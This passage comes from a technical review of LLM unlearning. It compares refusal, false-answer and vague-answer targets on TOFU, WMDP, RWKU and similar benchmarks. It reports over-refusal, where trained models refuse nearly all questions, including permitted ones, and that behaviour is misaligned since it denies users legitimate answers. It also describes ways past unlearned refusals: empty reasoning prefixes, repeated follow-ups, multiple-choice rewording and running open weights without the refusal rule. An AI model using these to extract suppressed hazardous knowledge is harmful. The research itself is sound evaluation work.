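Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\eta$ sets the strength of the shift. The shift lowers the probability of tokens that an expert would write more often than a novice, including both "Hermione" and "Ron", without anyone having to compile a dictionary.

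Gandikota and colleagues trained mainly on short passages and tested on the multiple-choice questions of WMDP, where guessing gets 25%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 71.3% to 32.2% on biosecurity and from 46.7% to 27.2% on cybersecurity, and lost only about two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the same comparison, RMU left biosecurity at 46.2% and lost seven points on MMLU. So token-by-token targets can have a large effect on questions in a format very different from the training text. The choice of target may not fully explain the result, because Gandikota and colleagues also trained only the model's early layers, where they found that changes were most precise. When they gave the released Harry Potter model a four-option version of Lynch and colleagues' trivia, they concluded that Eldan and Russinovich's rewriting had not fully removed the knowledge.

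Newer work seems to have dropped the name swap but kept the idea behind it. *CiPO* (2026), a method for models that reason at length before answering, starts from what the model would say if it had never learned the information. But it has the model write a complete false answer, including the reasoning, and then trains on that answer with a preference loss. *CUSE* (2026), which works on models that handle both images and text, keeps token-level targets. A frozen copy of the original model receives an extra instruction on how to avoid revealing the forgotten information. The model being trained doesn't see this instruction, and it learns to match the copy's predictions on replies it generates itself.

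*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) also varied the forget text, comparing excerpts from the Harry Potter novels with textbook-style chapters about them generated by a language model. The chapters gave consistently better unlearning. Unlike a scene from a novel, a textbook states its facts outright, much as an answer to a trivia question does, so using such chapters could partly remedy the weakness that Lynch and colleagues exposed.

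*DUET* (2026) also takes its targets from the original model's next-token predictions under a prompt, and Harry Potter is again one of its examples. The prompt makes the original model refuse to answer questions about the books, and the training data contains only those questions, with no passages from the books. The method matches only the logits of the most likely tokens, on the grounds that small shifts across a huge vocabulary are mostly noise.

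## Does training a model to say "I don't know" carry over to other forms of the same question?

Refusal targets are much easier to prepare than generic labels. But the model only sees refusals after the kind of question used in training, so it may learn to refuse that kind of question and still keep the fact. Most experiments that tried other question forms found this, and also found that models refused questions they should still have answered.

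### Turning answers into refusals

Training with TOFU's IDK loss replaces the true answer to each question about a forget-set author with a randomly chosen stock refusal. In the same run, the model also trains on questions about the other authors, with their true answers. The questions in both sets cover the same topics, such as where an author was born, what their parents did for a living or how many novels they published. The author's identity is therefore the only cue for whether to refuse.

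Rejection tuning (RT) applies the same loss to questions about real people. The forget set consists of questions about one person, each with a refusal as its answer.

In all the DPO results below, the preferred response is a refusal, paired with the answer it should replace. Yuan and colleagues take that answer from the dataset in their TOFU experiments, while Ye and colleagues use the model's own answer from before unlearning. Because DPO also directly lowers the probability of the true answer, one might expect it to cause more forgetting than RT.

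### Four forms of the same facts

Ye and colleagues built the ORT benchmark in 2025 to measure how far forgetting extends beyond the form of the training data. It covers the same 200 famous people as RWKU, using plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, and questions that the model must answer one character at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, rewrote the plain questions into the character-by-character form and the fill-in-the-blank sentences into multiple choice, so each rewritten item tests the same fact as its original. The benchmark has 12,294 forget items and 22,758 retain items.

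The experiments used two models from 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, removing knowledge of one person at a time and averaging results over the first 100 people. Every method trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) for five epochs. RT and DPO trained on question-answer pairs, while GA and NPO trained on running text about the person. The training data described for each method contains only material to be forgotten, so nothing in these runs explicitly protected other knowledge.

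The score is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Before unlearning, Llama's average score was 46% for plain questions, 77% for fill-in-the-blank, 71% for multiple choice and 42% for answers spelled out. The next table shows the percentage by which each method reduced these scores. The first number in each cell is for the forget set, where a large reduction is good, and the second is for the retain set, where it is bad.

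| Method | Plain question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT | 58.12 / 48.11 | 34.03 / 29.11 | 5.67 / 5.29 | 19.23 / 13.91 |
| DPO | 48.89 / 33.03 | 27.32 / 20.42 | 4.45 / 1.20 | 11.63 / 6.07 |
| GA | 42.47 / 8.43 | 48.95 / 20.98 | 20.03 / 8.35 | 14.62 / 4.22 |
| NPO | 46.81 / 6.35 | 53.37 / 21.27 | 19.63 / 6.92 | 17.33 / 5.32 |

RT did best on the form it was trained on and got worse as the test moved away from it. On multiple choice, it lowered the probability of the correct letter only from 71.48% to 67.43%, so a user who was refused when asking for King's first published novel could list four titles and would usually get the right one. Guessing limits how far this figure can fall, but GA and NPO still cut it by about 20%.

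RT cut the probability of correct answers to plain questions by 58.12% on the forget set, but it also cut it by 48.11% on the retain set. In percentage points, Llama lost slightly more on the retain set (28.3) than on the forget set (26.8). Most of what looks like forgetting is therefore a general tendency to refuse plain questions, and Ye and colleagues did see the model refuse questions unrelated to the person it was meant to forget. DPO lowered probabilities on the retain set less, but it also forgot less than RT in every question form, even though it directly penalizes the true answer.

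Refusal training was incomplete even on plain questions, where Llama still gave the correct answer an average probability of 19% after RT. That average could come from a moderate probability on every question or a high probability on a minority of them.

GA and NPO look better than refusal training on almost every measure, but the comparison can't show whether refusals cause the gap, because these two methods both lack a replacement target and train on a different kind of text. They use running text, which doesn't tie the change to questions. This may explain why their results on plain questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences were so similar. They were weakest when the answers were made of tokens that training had not suppressed, such as option letters and single characters.

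Mistral complicates the picture:

| Method | Plain question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT | 33.13 / 13.49 | 24.48 / 35.37 | 11.41 / 12.19 | rose 3.21 / rose 7.43 |
| DPO | 36.23 / 15.76 | 38.07 / 29.06 | 10.84 / 11.04 | 51.42 / 45.35 |
| GA | 42.50 / 16.12 | 41.21 / 15.99 | 3.04 / 1.20 | 54.78 / 41.51 |
| NPO | 53.13 / 27.39 | 55.17 / 31.61 | 3.50 / 0.76 | 79.51 / 71.56 |

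On multiple choice, the refusal methods now lowered Mistral's forget-set scores more than GA and NPO did. Retain-set scores fell by just as much, so the model had become worse at multiple choice in general, and the drop is not evidence that refusals carry over. On fill-in-the-blank sentences, RT lowered retain-set scores more than forget-set scores. DPO's large drop on spelled-out answers is also mostly general damage, as is NPO's larger one.

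Plain questions are the only form where refusal training clearly lowered performance on the forget set more than on the retain set on both models. Its effect on general ability also depended on the form of the test. RT and DPO hardly changed Llama's scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which Ye and colleagues ran as multiple-choice tests, but both methods lowered its score on TriviaQA, where the model writes a short answer.

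### When the model refuses everything

Over-refusal is worse when the forget set is larger, and an ordinary retain loss does not prevent it. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to refuse questions about some authors in the TOFU dataset while continuing to train it on true answers about the others. After it had learned to refuse 200 questions about 10 authors, it refused nearly everything. Its replies to questions about the other 190 authors had a ROUGE score of 0.013 against the true answers, and its score on general knowledge questions, such as where to find the Eiffel Tower, was zero.

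The model had not lost those answers. The average probability of each token in the retain answers, given the tokens before it, was still 0.74. Yuan and colleagues attribute the refusals to the retain loss, which trains the model to keep the true answer likely but has no term that makes a refusal unlikely. The questions about the two groups of authors are so similar that raising the probability of a refusal for one group raises it for the other. A reply can start with "Sorry" or "I" while every later token of the true answer stays easy to predict, so the average token probability barely changes.

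Their remedy is the answer-preservation (AP) loss. For a retain question $x$ with true answer $y$ and a stock refusal $y'$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{AP} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The loss is small when the true answer is much more likely than the refusal. Its gradient pushes the refusal down and the answer up together, with a strength of

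$$W = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. If the true answer starts out $10^{20}$ times as likely as the refusal, $W$ is about 0.01 and the loss has little effect. If refusal training spills over until the two are equally likely, $W$ rises to 0.5, and if the refusal becomes $10^{10}$ times as likely as the answer, $W$ reaches 0.91. The loss therefore protects the answer more strongly as the damage grows. It resembles NPO with the refusal as the unwanted text, but it compares the refusal's probability with that of the true answer instead of with its probability under a frozen copy of the model.

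The next table compares refusal training (IDK) with the ordinary retain loss and with AP. The first three result columns give the ROUGE score of the model's replies, and the last gives the average token probability of the true answers in the forget set.

| Share of authors to forget | Retain loss | Forget set | Retain set | World facts | Probability of forget answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ordinary | 0.010 | 0.473 | 0.866 | 0.716 |
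| 1% | AP | 0.013 | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.724 |
| 5% | Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.596 |
| 5% | AP | 0.031 | 0.757 | 0.886 | 0.708 |
| 10% | Ordinary | 0.011 | 0.142 | 0.029 | 0.736 |
| 10% | AP | 0.043 | 0.714 | 0.886 | 0.696 |

AP solves most of the over-refusal problem on this benchmark. DPO with refusals also over-refused. With an ordinary retain loss, it lost all measured utility on the 5% and 10% forget sets, and adding AP restored utility to 0.72 and 0.70, respectively.

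With either retain loss, the model refuses almost every forget question, but the last column shows that it still gives the tokens of the true answer an average probability of 0.60 to 0.74. NPO with an ordinary retain loss brought this figure down to between 0.09 and 0.13. A high probability doesn't prove that a user could extract the answer, because each token is scored as if the model had already written the correct tokens before it. But it does mean that the training changed the model's reply without removing much of the knowledge behind it. Yuan and colleagues also scored forgetting on the same questions they used in training, so AP's good results don't show whether the refusals extend to a rephrased or reversed question.

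They repeated the experiment on real people whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct already knew about. They picked 20 people to forget, 20 for the retain loss and 20 for testing what the model kept, with 20 questions about each person. With the ordinary retain loss, the model refused almost all questions about the third group, and its ROUGE score on them was 0.0015. With AP the score was 0.71, compared with 0.78 before unlearning.

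TriviaQA accuracy still fell, from 51.1% for the original model to 24.8% after refusal training with the ordinary retain loss and 33.6% with AP. DPO with refusals reduced it to 8.6%. But NPO, which trains no refusals, reduced it to zero. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA suffers because its short questions and answers look like the forget set. If they are right, the form of the training questions is partly responsible for over-refusal.

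The strength of the fine-tuning also matters. With LoRA and an ordinary retain loss, refusal training barely changed the replies on TOFU's 1% and 5% forget sets. Forget efficacy, which is one minus the average of five scores on the forget set, was 0.28 and 0.26, compared with 0.77 and 0.80 when all the weights were trained. With AP, the LoRA runs reached 0.68 and 0.74. Ye and colleagues also used LoRA, which may partly explain why their models still answered so many plain questions after refusal training.

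AP has a weakness when requests to forget arrive one after another. Yuan and colleagues removed 10% of the TOFU authors at a time, nine times in a row, so the retain set kept shrinking. By the last rounds, the model's utility had dropped to nearly zero. It could still answer questions about the few remaining authors, but it had lost general knowledge that the retain set no longer covered. Adding unrelated instruction data to bring the retain set up to 2,000 samples largely fixed this. AP protects the kinds of question that appear in the retain set, so what it preserves depends on how that set is chosen.

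### Refusing in the middle of a thought

Some models write out a chain of reasoning, called a trace, before their final answer. The forgotten fact can appear in either, so the developer can choose where to put the refusal. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, added traces to the TOFU questions and trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on them. To make the traces realistic, they had DeepSeek-R1 reason about similar questions on real authors, then had GPT-4o write traces for the fictitious authors in the same style.

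They trained refusals in three places:

- **Answer only.** The final answer becomes "I don't know", while the original trace stays in the input and the loss ignores it.
- **Direct.** "I don't know" replaces the trace and, separately, the answer.
- **Reasoned.** GPT-4o writes a new trace that starts on the question in a natural way, grows confused or hesitant, and ends without an answer.

Three scores from 0 to 1 summarize the results, and higher is better for each. Utility covers the retain set, real authors and world facts. Answer forgetting measures how little the final answer resembles the true one. Reasoning forgetting compares each step of the original trace with the most similar step in the new one, and adds a GPT-4o judgment of how much of the answer the trace reveals. The table shows the results for forgetting 1% of the authors.

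| Refusal | Utility | Answer forgetting | Reasoning forgetting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned | 0.6037 | 0.6750 | 0.5347 | 0.6045 |
| Answer only | 0.6790 | 0.9184 | 0.0816 | 0.5597 |
| Direct | 0.6949 | 0.3433 | 0.4072 | 0.4818 |

The answer-only refusal hides the final answer best but leaves the reasoning nearly untouched. The model reasons its way to the fact, then says it doesn't know it. This forgetting is worthless if users can read the trace, though it might look like the best of the three if they can't. The direct refusal hides the answer least effectively. Yoon and colleagues argue that a reasoned refusal does better because its trace follows a coherent path to uncertainty, which blocks routes the model could have used to rebuild the answer.

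The averages overstate the reasoned refusal's advantage. It has the lowest utility of the three refusals at every forget-set size, and its lead nearly disappears as the set grows. At 5%, it averages 0.4758, against 0.4737 for the answer-only refusal. At 10%, the scores are 0.4002 for reasoned, 0.3860 for direct and 0.3292 for answer-only, which reverses the order of the last two. Gradient ascent on the trace alone scores 0.4547 at 10%, higher than any of the refusals.

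Yoon and colleagues also tested the model without changing the question's wording, by forcing it to start with an empty reasoning trace (ZeroThink) or a short phrase saying that it could answer without much thought (LessThink). By the fourth epoch of training with direct refusals, the model's normal replies overlapped so little with the true answers that forgetting seemed complete, but the overlap was still high when the reasoning was cut short. Training had tied the refusal to a reply that opens with a refusing trace, so the model went back to answering without that opening. Users can set this kind of prefix on many systems that expose the raw model, which makes it a realistic way around the refusal.

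### Asking a second time

A model that says "I don't know" may not stand by that answer when the user presses. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested this in unlearned models, using biosecurity questions from WMDP in open-ended form. They counted how often each model refused, then asked the models that had refused, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and told them to reply only yes or no. A "yes" or another refusal counted as consistent.

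They tested refusal training with AP on a model with 8 billion parameters, which they label Llama-3-8B in a table and Qwen3-8B in the text. The trained model refused 15.01% of the questions, compared with 5.92% for the original. After a single follow-up, it stood by only 35.46% of its refusals, while the original stood by 94.12%. Multiplying these rates gives about 5.3% of all questions for the trained model and 5.6% for the original, so training did not increase the share of questions the model still refused after the follow-up. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the questions fell only slightly, from 71.09% to 70.70%.

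A model that answers "no" on this test has stopped refusing without revealing any fact, and a model that tends to agree will score well by answering "yes". The original model's 94% may partly reflect such a tendency. The 15% refusal rate also suggests that the training had little effect, so the collapse may be weaker evidence about well-trained refusals.

Gu and colleagues also added a fifth option meaning "I don't know" to multiple-choice questions, so that the model could refuse. Refusal training made the model slightly less likely to choose this option, which it picked 9.77% of the time, compared with 12.14% for the original model. As a control, they replaced the option with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. The original model chose that sentence 2.36% of the time and the refusal-trained model 1.86%, so both models' choices depended at least partly on the content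 of the options.

The control matters more for methods based on gradient ascent. NPO models chose the "I don't know" option 71.01% of the time, but they chose the sentence about California 71.12% of the time when it replaced that option, because they had developed a preference for the letter E. When Gu and colleagues moved the extra option to random positions, NPO's rates for both versions dropped to roughly 20%, which is chance for five options. In the same randomized test, the refusal-trained model chose "I don't know" 22.36% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 19.61%, so its choices there also had little to do with ignorance.

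Removing the knowledge before training the model to refuse gave a more promising result. Gu and colleagues unlearned Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with RMU, which pushes activations toward a random vector, and then trained it to refuse. The model refused 63.41% of the questions, compared with 1.36% after RMU alone, but it maintained its refusal through the follow-up on only 26.17% of the questions.

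Their own method, ReVa, trains the refusal into the model's activations instead of its text. They wrote 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a particular private individual has, and instructed the RMU-unlearned model to admit when it doesn't know. They recorded its activations at the last token before it began its reply and averaged them into a "refusal vector" $\mathbf{r}$ for each layer. Further training then pulls the activations on forget-set text toward this vector:

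$$\mathcal{L}_{ReVa} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)} \sum_{t \in x} \left\lVert M_\theta^{(l)}(t; x) - c\,\mathbf{r} \right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$M_\theta^{(l)}(t; x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for token $t$, $L(x)$ is the number of tokens, and $c$ is a scale. This is RMU's loss with the random vector replaced by $\mathbf{r}$. The method also uses a strong retain loss on Wikipedia text. Layer 18 of Zephyr's 32 worked best.

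| Model | Refuses at first | Refuses and holds after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 1.85% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
| RMU, then refusal fine-tuning | 63.41% | 26.17% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% |

When ReVa was applied after BLUR, a variant of RMU that puts more emphasis on preserving retained knowledge, its refusals held almost every time. ReVa also left general ability nearly intact, with an MMLU score of 57.56 compared with 58.5 for the original model. Training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for refusal training with AP.

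The gains depend on the earlier erasure with RMU. When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa to a model that had not gone through RMU, it refused only 2.43% of the questions and kept all its multiple-choice accuracy. They read this as support for erasing first. It could also mean that the refusal vector is easier to reach once RMU has scrambled the activations, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

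Even the combined method didn't extend the refusals to every form of the question. On multiple choice, the model unlearned with RMU and ReVa picked "I don't know" on about 7% of the questions, fewer than with RMU alone. Its accuracy was near chance, so it had lost the answers but guessed instead of saying so. Refusals also became less frequent in longer conversations. Over five rounds of paraphrased follow-ups, the refusal rate fell from 63.98% to 51.52%, 41.20%, 31.78% and finally 25.49%. In each round, the model's answers agreed with those of the previous round about 77% to 81% of the time. This is an improvement on fine-tuned refusals when a user asks twice, but a user who kept asking could still get past many of the refusals.

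### Erase first, refuse by rule

If refusals depend on the form of the question because the model learns them from questions, one option is to stop letting the model decide when to refuse. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to become unsure about the forget set, then uses a fixed rule that swaps in a refusal whenever the model seems too unsure.

Their measure of uncertainty is the free energy of the model's next-token scores. If $z(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ and $T$ a temperature setting, the energy at one position is

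$$E = -T \log \sum_{v} e^{z(v)/T}$$

With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and $T = 1$, logits of 12, 2 and 1 give an energy of about −12, because one logit is much larger than the others. Logits of 3, 2 and 1 give about −3.4. Energy is therefore lower for a confident continuation than for a vague one. Because energy depends on all the logits, raising it doesn't target the tokens of one particular answer, whereas NPO and DPO do.

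The training loss has two parts on top of the usual retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{energy} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\sum_i \max\left(m_f^i - E^i,\, 0\right)^2 + \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\sum_j \max\left(E^j - m_r^j,\, 0\right)^2$$

The first part pushes the energy on forget-set answers above a margin $m_f$, and the second keeps the energy on retain answers below a margin $m_r$. Setting the margins by hand worked worse, so Yang and colleagues compute them from the original model. The forget margin is the energy computed from only the lower half of that model's ranked logits, and the retain margin is the energy computed from only the upper half.

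When the trained model replies to a user, the system averages the energies of the reply's $k$ most uncertain tokens. If the average exceeds a threshold halfway between the typical margins of the two sets, the system replaces the reply with a stock refusal, so the model never has to learn which questions to refuse.

In principle, a model could satisfy the loss and keep its answers, because subtracting the same number from every logit raises the energy without changing any probability. The results on TOFU suggest that this didn't happen. The table gives scores out of 10 for Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning 10% of the authors. Erasing quality combines how easily the answer can be extracted, the probability of a paraphrased answer, ROUGE and the truth ratio, and is high only if all four are good. An LLM judge scores the quality of the replies to forget questions.

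| Method | Erasing | Retention | Quality of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 7.46 | 6.14 |
| DPO | 6.12 | 6.83 | 7.28 |
| NPO | 6.63 | 6.61 | 1.01 |
| Energy training with refusal | 9.55 | 7.43 | 8.68 |

DPO gives readable replies but erases somewhat less than NPO, which makes replies nearly unreadable. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, DPO's erasing score was only 2.66, compared with 9.53 for the energy method. DPO's replies score high partly because a stock refusal is always fluent and never invents a fact.

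The rule also detected forget-set questions more reliably than systems that try to detect them without changing the model's weights. On the same Llama model, it detected all of them, in their original wording and under jailbreak prompts. A method that lists the forbidden material in the prompt detected 77.8% in the original wording but only 31.4% under jailbreak prompts, while a separate guardrail model detected 96.8% and 95.6%. In further tests with Llama-3.2-3B, Yang and colleagues found that the rule lost little effectiveness under translated questions, jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the knowledge. They also reduced accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions to about chance. These tests go beyond the trained questions, but they don't include reversed or one-hop questions about the TOFU authors.

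On *MUSE*, where the models have to forget novels or news articles, their scores on the material they should have kept also fell by about a quarter. For the news articles, the score on questions about the forgotten material went from 62.93 to 0.75, while the score on the material to be kept fell from 54.31 to 39.12. For the novels, the score on the material to be kept fell from 67.01 to 50.45. The other methods that Yang and colleagues tested did even more damage to the retained material.

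The refusal comes from a rule outside the model's weights. Someone who downloads the model can run it without that rule and read the model's own reply, so for open-weight models all the protection has to come from the erasing step.

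## Do plausible false answers make a model forget more broadly than refusals?

There is only weak evidence that training on false answers reaches closer to the stored fact than training on refusals. One might expect it to, because a model can learn a stock refusal as a habit of opening with "Sorry" or "I" whatever the question, whereas a model that learns to call *The Salt Orchard* Stephen King's first novel still has to work out what the question asks. False answers keep the model's replies readable, but most of the forgetting seems to come from the part of the loss that lowers the probability of the true answer.

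### Several false answers per question

In alternate preference optimization (AltPO), Mekala and colleagues show the model a question about one of TOFU's fictitious authors with its true answer, and ask for another version "with some alternate plausible facts that change answer details". They sample five versions per question. The father of one author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, is a civil engineer. The model's versions made him a florist, a dentist, an audiologist and, in two identical sentences, a renowned chef.

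Each false answer $y_a$ then serves as the preferred response in DPO, with the true answer $y$ as the rejected one. The ordinary prediction loss, weighted by $w_r$, protects the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{AltPO} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(y_a, y \mid x)\big] + w_r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Using five answers per question makes the forget set five times as large, so Mekala and colleagues train for two epochs instead of ten to match the compute used by the other methods. They compare AltPO with NPO, which has no replacement target, and with IdkPO, which is DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred response. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-chat after unlearning 10% of the authors, averaged over three runs.

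| Method | Forget quality | Utility on other material | Sensible replies to forget questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that never saw the forget set | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| IdkPO | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The GPT-4o mini judge's scores, in the last column, show the clearest difference. The judge accepts a clear refusal, so IdkPO's score of 0.65 means that about a third of its replies were worse than that. Asked about one author's father, the IdkPO model wrote "hh alloof. hopefully." AltPO's failures were milder, mostly small changes to the author's name.

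The forget-quality column is less informative. It is a p-value, and all three methods score above the 0.05 threshold, so AltPO's 0.74 against NPO's 0.68 doesn't show that AltPO forgot more. IdkPO's score had a standard deviation of 0.26 across the three runs. When 5% of the authors were to be forgotten, the scores were close, at 0.24 for NPO, 0.18 for IdkPO and 0.26 for AltPO. The refusal target scored clearly lower on the smaller and newer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where IdkPO got 0.009, NPO 0.12 and AltPO 0.51.

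None of these scores tests an unseen question form. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which rewords the correct answer but keeps the training question. The judge also scores replies to the training questions, and the utility score covers other people and general facts. AltPO's results therefore don't show whether its models would still answer a reversed or multiple-choice question. Forget quality probably also favors false-answer targets, because the truth ratio rises when wrong answers in the usual format become more likely. AltPO trains the model to produce such answers, while IdkPO does not.

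### What the false answers contribute

Mekala and colleagues then removed parts of the loss one at a time. Training only toward the false answers, with cross-entropy, gave a forget quality of $2.2 \times 10^{-15}$. The model scored $2.2 \times 10^{-20}$ before unlearning, and both scores fail the test completely. A DPO-style loss without the rejected answer did little better, at $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$. Adding gradient ascent on the true answer to the cross-entropy version raised the score to 0.14, but the share of sensible replies fell to about half. Only the full DPO loss produced both high forget quality and sensible replies.

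NPO, which penalizes the true answer and has no replacement target, already reaches 0.68. Together, these results suggest that on TOFU the penalty on the true answer causes the forgetting, while the false answers give the model something coherent to write instead. A model can learn to say "florist" and still give "civil engineer" almost as high a probability as before, because neither of the first two losses penalizes the true answer.

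The false answers can come from a model other than the one being unlearned. Those written by a base Llama-2-7B that had never seen the TOFU authors worked about as well as the model's own, with a forget quality of 0.71. This is useful when the model being unlearned follows instructions badly and includes parts of the true answer in its false ones.

### Invented biographies and refusals on the same probes

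The RWKU benchmark comes closest to a direct test of breadth. Jin and colleagues compared rejection tuning (RT) with a form of DPO trained on invented content, and scored both on several question forms. For DPO, the preferred text was a short biography that the original model made up after being told it didn't know the person to be forgotten. The rejected text was a biography it wrote after being told it knew the person well. The same model also wrote RT's questions about the person.

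The table gives ROUGE-L recall, in percent, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with all its weights trained, averaged over 100 people forgotten one at a time. The nine kinds of adversarial probe include reversed questions, multiple choice, aliases, other languages and prompts that press the model to answer. Neighbor questions cover related knowledge that the model should keep, such as who played Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*.

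| Method | Forget: fill-in-the-blank | Forget: plain question | Forget: adversarial | Neighbor: fill-in-the-blank | Neighbor: plain question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 95.6 | 85.3 |
| RT (refusals) | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 86.9 | 45.6 |
| DPO (invented biographies) | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 59.2 | 51.3 |
| NPO (no target) | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 76.0 | 69.9 |

Refusal training removed 63 points on plain questions but only 13 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. The invented biographies removed between 36 and 40 points on every form. Judged by how even the effect was, the false answers made the model forget more broadly.

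The losses on neighboring knowledge undermine this reading, because a model that has become worse at answering everything will also have an even profile across question forms. The invented biographies lowered scores on neighboring knowledge by 36 points for fill-in-the-blank sentences and 34 for plain questions, almost as much as they lowered scores on the forget set. Across all forms, DPO lost 0.94 points of neighboring knowledge for each point of forgetting, compared with 0.50 for refusals and 0.34 for NPO.

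RT did better on the adversarial probes than expected from its fill-in-the-blank score. Most of these probes are questions with a role, a hint or an opening phrase added, so they resemble RT's training data more than a Wikipedia sentence with a gap does. The biographies used to train the other method are more like the Wikipedia sentences. The two methods therefore differ in the form of their training text as well as in their target, and either difference could explain why RT's forgetting was narrow and the other method's was even.

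NPO is a cleaner comparison for the invented biographies. Jin and colleagues trained it on the same kind of true biographies as DPO, with the same loss minus the preferred text, which in DPO is the invented biography. NPO improved forgetting on every form and preserved more neighboring knowledge. The match isn't exact because they tuned the learning rate separately for each method, but there is no sign here that the invented text helped.

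The results also depend on how strongly the model is trained. When Jin and colleagues trained with LoRA instead, both methods caused far less forgetting. RT left fill-in-the-blank recall at 85.4, practically where it started, while DPO lowered it to 75.3. On Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, RT barely changed overall recall on the forget set, which went from 51.8 to 51.7. DPO lowered it to 26.6, but recall of neighboring knowledge also dropped from 58.3 to 40.1. RT, the refusal method, was more stable when they tried to remove between 10 and 50 people at once, while DPO could not complete the forgetting and preserve the rest of the model's performance.

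Mekala and colleagues attribute the collateral damage in this experiment to the missing retain loss. RWKU's version of DPO does not train the model to keep giving true answers about other people, whereas AltPO trains on retain answers throughout. That criticism seems fair, but it also applies to RWKU's refusal training, which had no retain loss either and did less damage.

### Vague answers to varied questions

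Some replacement answers are vague but not false. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rewrites both the questions and the answers, making the answers deliberately vague. A model that can give the email address of Isabella Marquez, an invented person, learns to reply that people can reach her through conventional electronic communication channels.

The method starts from each question-answer pair in the forget set and has a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write four kinds of variation on the question:

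- a simple rewording
- a version with some situation added
- a version with noise in the text
- a version that changes the logic of the question, such as asking for the parts of an email address instead of the address

DeepSeek-V3 then writes a vague answer to each variation. The answer has to be relevant, leave out the original content and introduce no new sensitive details. A second pass checks these requirements step by step and sends answers that fail back for rewriting. Xu and colleagues also split each new answer in two, so that the model learns to complete a statement as well as answer a question. They then mix in general question-answer and chat data. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on all of this data plus two retain losses, with no term that penalizes the original answer.

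They tested Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU and on KnowUnDo, a benchmark of sensitive questions and answers that GPT-4 generated. The forgetting rate counts a reply as forgotten if it contains too few of the key names and details in the true answer, or if a separate model judges that it contradicts that answer. The retention rate counts a reply as retained if it contains enough of those details and is not judged to contradict the true answer.

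| Method | KnowUnDo: forgotten | KnowUnDo: retained | TOFU: forgotten | TOFU: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| NPO | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| ReLearn | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Gradient ascent's perfect score came from broken output. The model it produced answered the question about Marquez by repeating the word "at" 128 times. GPT-4o rated the fluency of replies to KnowUnDo's forget questions at 4.94 out of 5 for ReLearn and 1.12 for NPO.

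ReLearn's forgetting rates come from questions it hadn't trained on. KnowUnDo has separate test questions, and the TOFU test used the original wording, while ReLearn trained only on the variations. Gradient ascent and NPO had trained on the TOFU test questions. The test questions are ordinary questions with short factual answers, so the results show that the forgetting carried over to new wordings, but they don't test whether it carries over to multiple-choice or reversed questions.

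Xu and colleagues also report that ReLearn's forgetting is more robust to a jailbreak prompt and to a change in number format. With the jailbreak prompt, its forgetting rate rose from 0.87 to 0.93, while NPO's fell from 0.99 to 0.90 and gradient ascent's from 1.00 to 0.95, so all three ended at similar levels. When they stored the weights in a different 16-bit format, NPO's rate fell from 0.88 to 0.72 and ReLearn's stayed at 0.73.

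NPO's most telling failure was to produce an email address for Marquez that differed from the true one by a single letter. Xu and colleagues explain such cases as a seesaw, in which lowering the probability of one revealing token raises that of the next, as with "Ron" and "Hermione" in the Harry Potter experiments. If this continues, the model eventually chooses among random tokens. Training toward a new answer avoids this because it shifts the probability to the tokens of that answer.

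These experiments didn't compare ReLearn with a refusal method, so they don't show whether vague answers work better than refusals. They also changed the questions and the answers together, so refusals paired with the same four kinds of question variation might have generalized just as well. The pipeline also takes a fair amount of time and compute, with data generation and training for KnowUnDo using about four hours and 1.15 million input tokens.

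### Do false answers only hide the fact?

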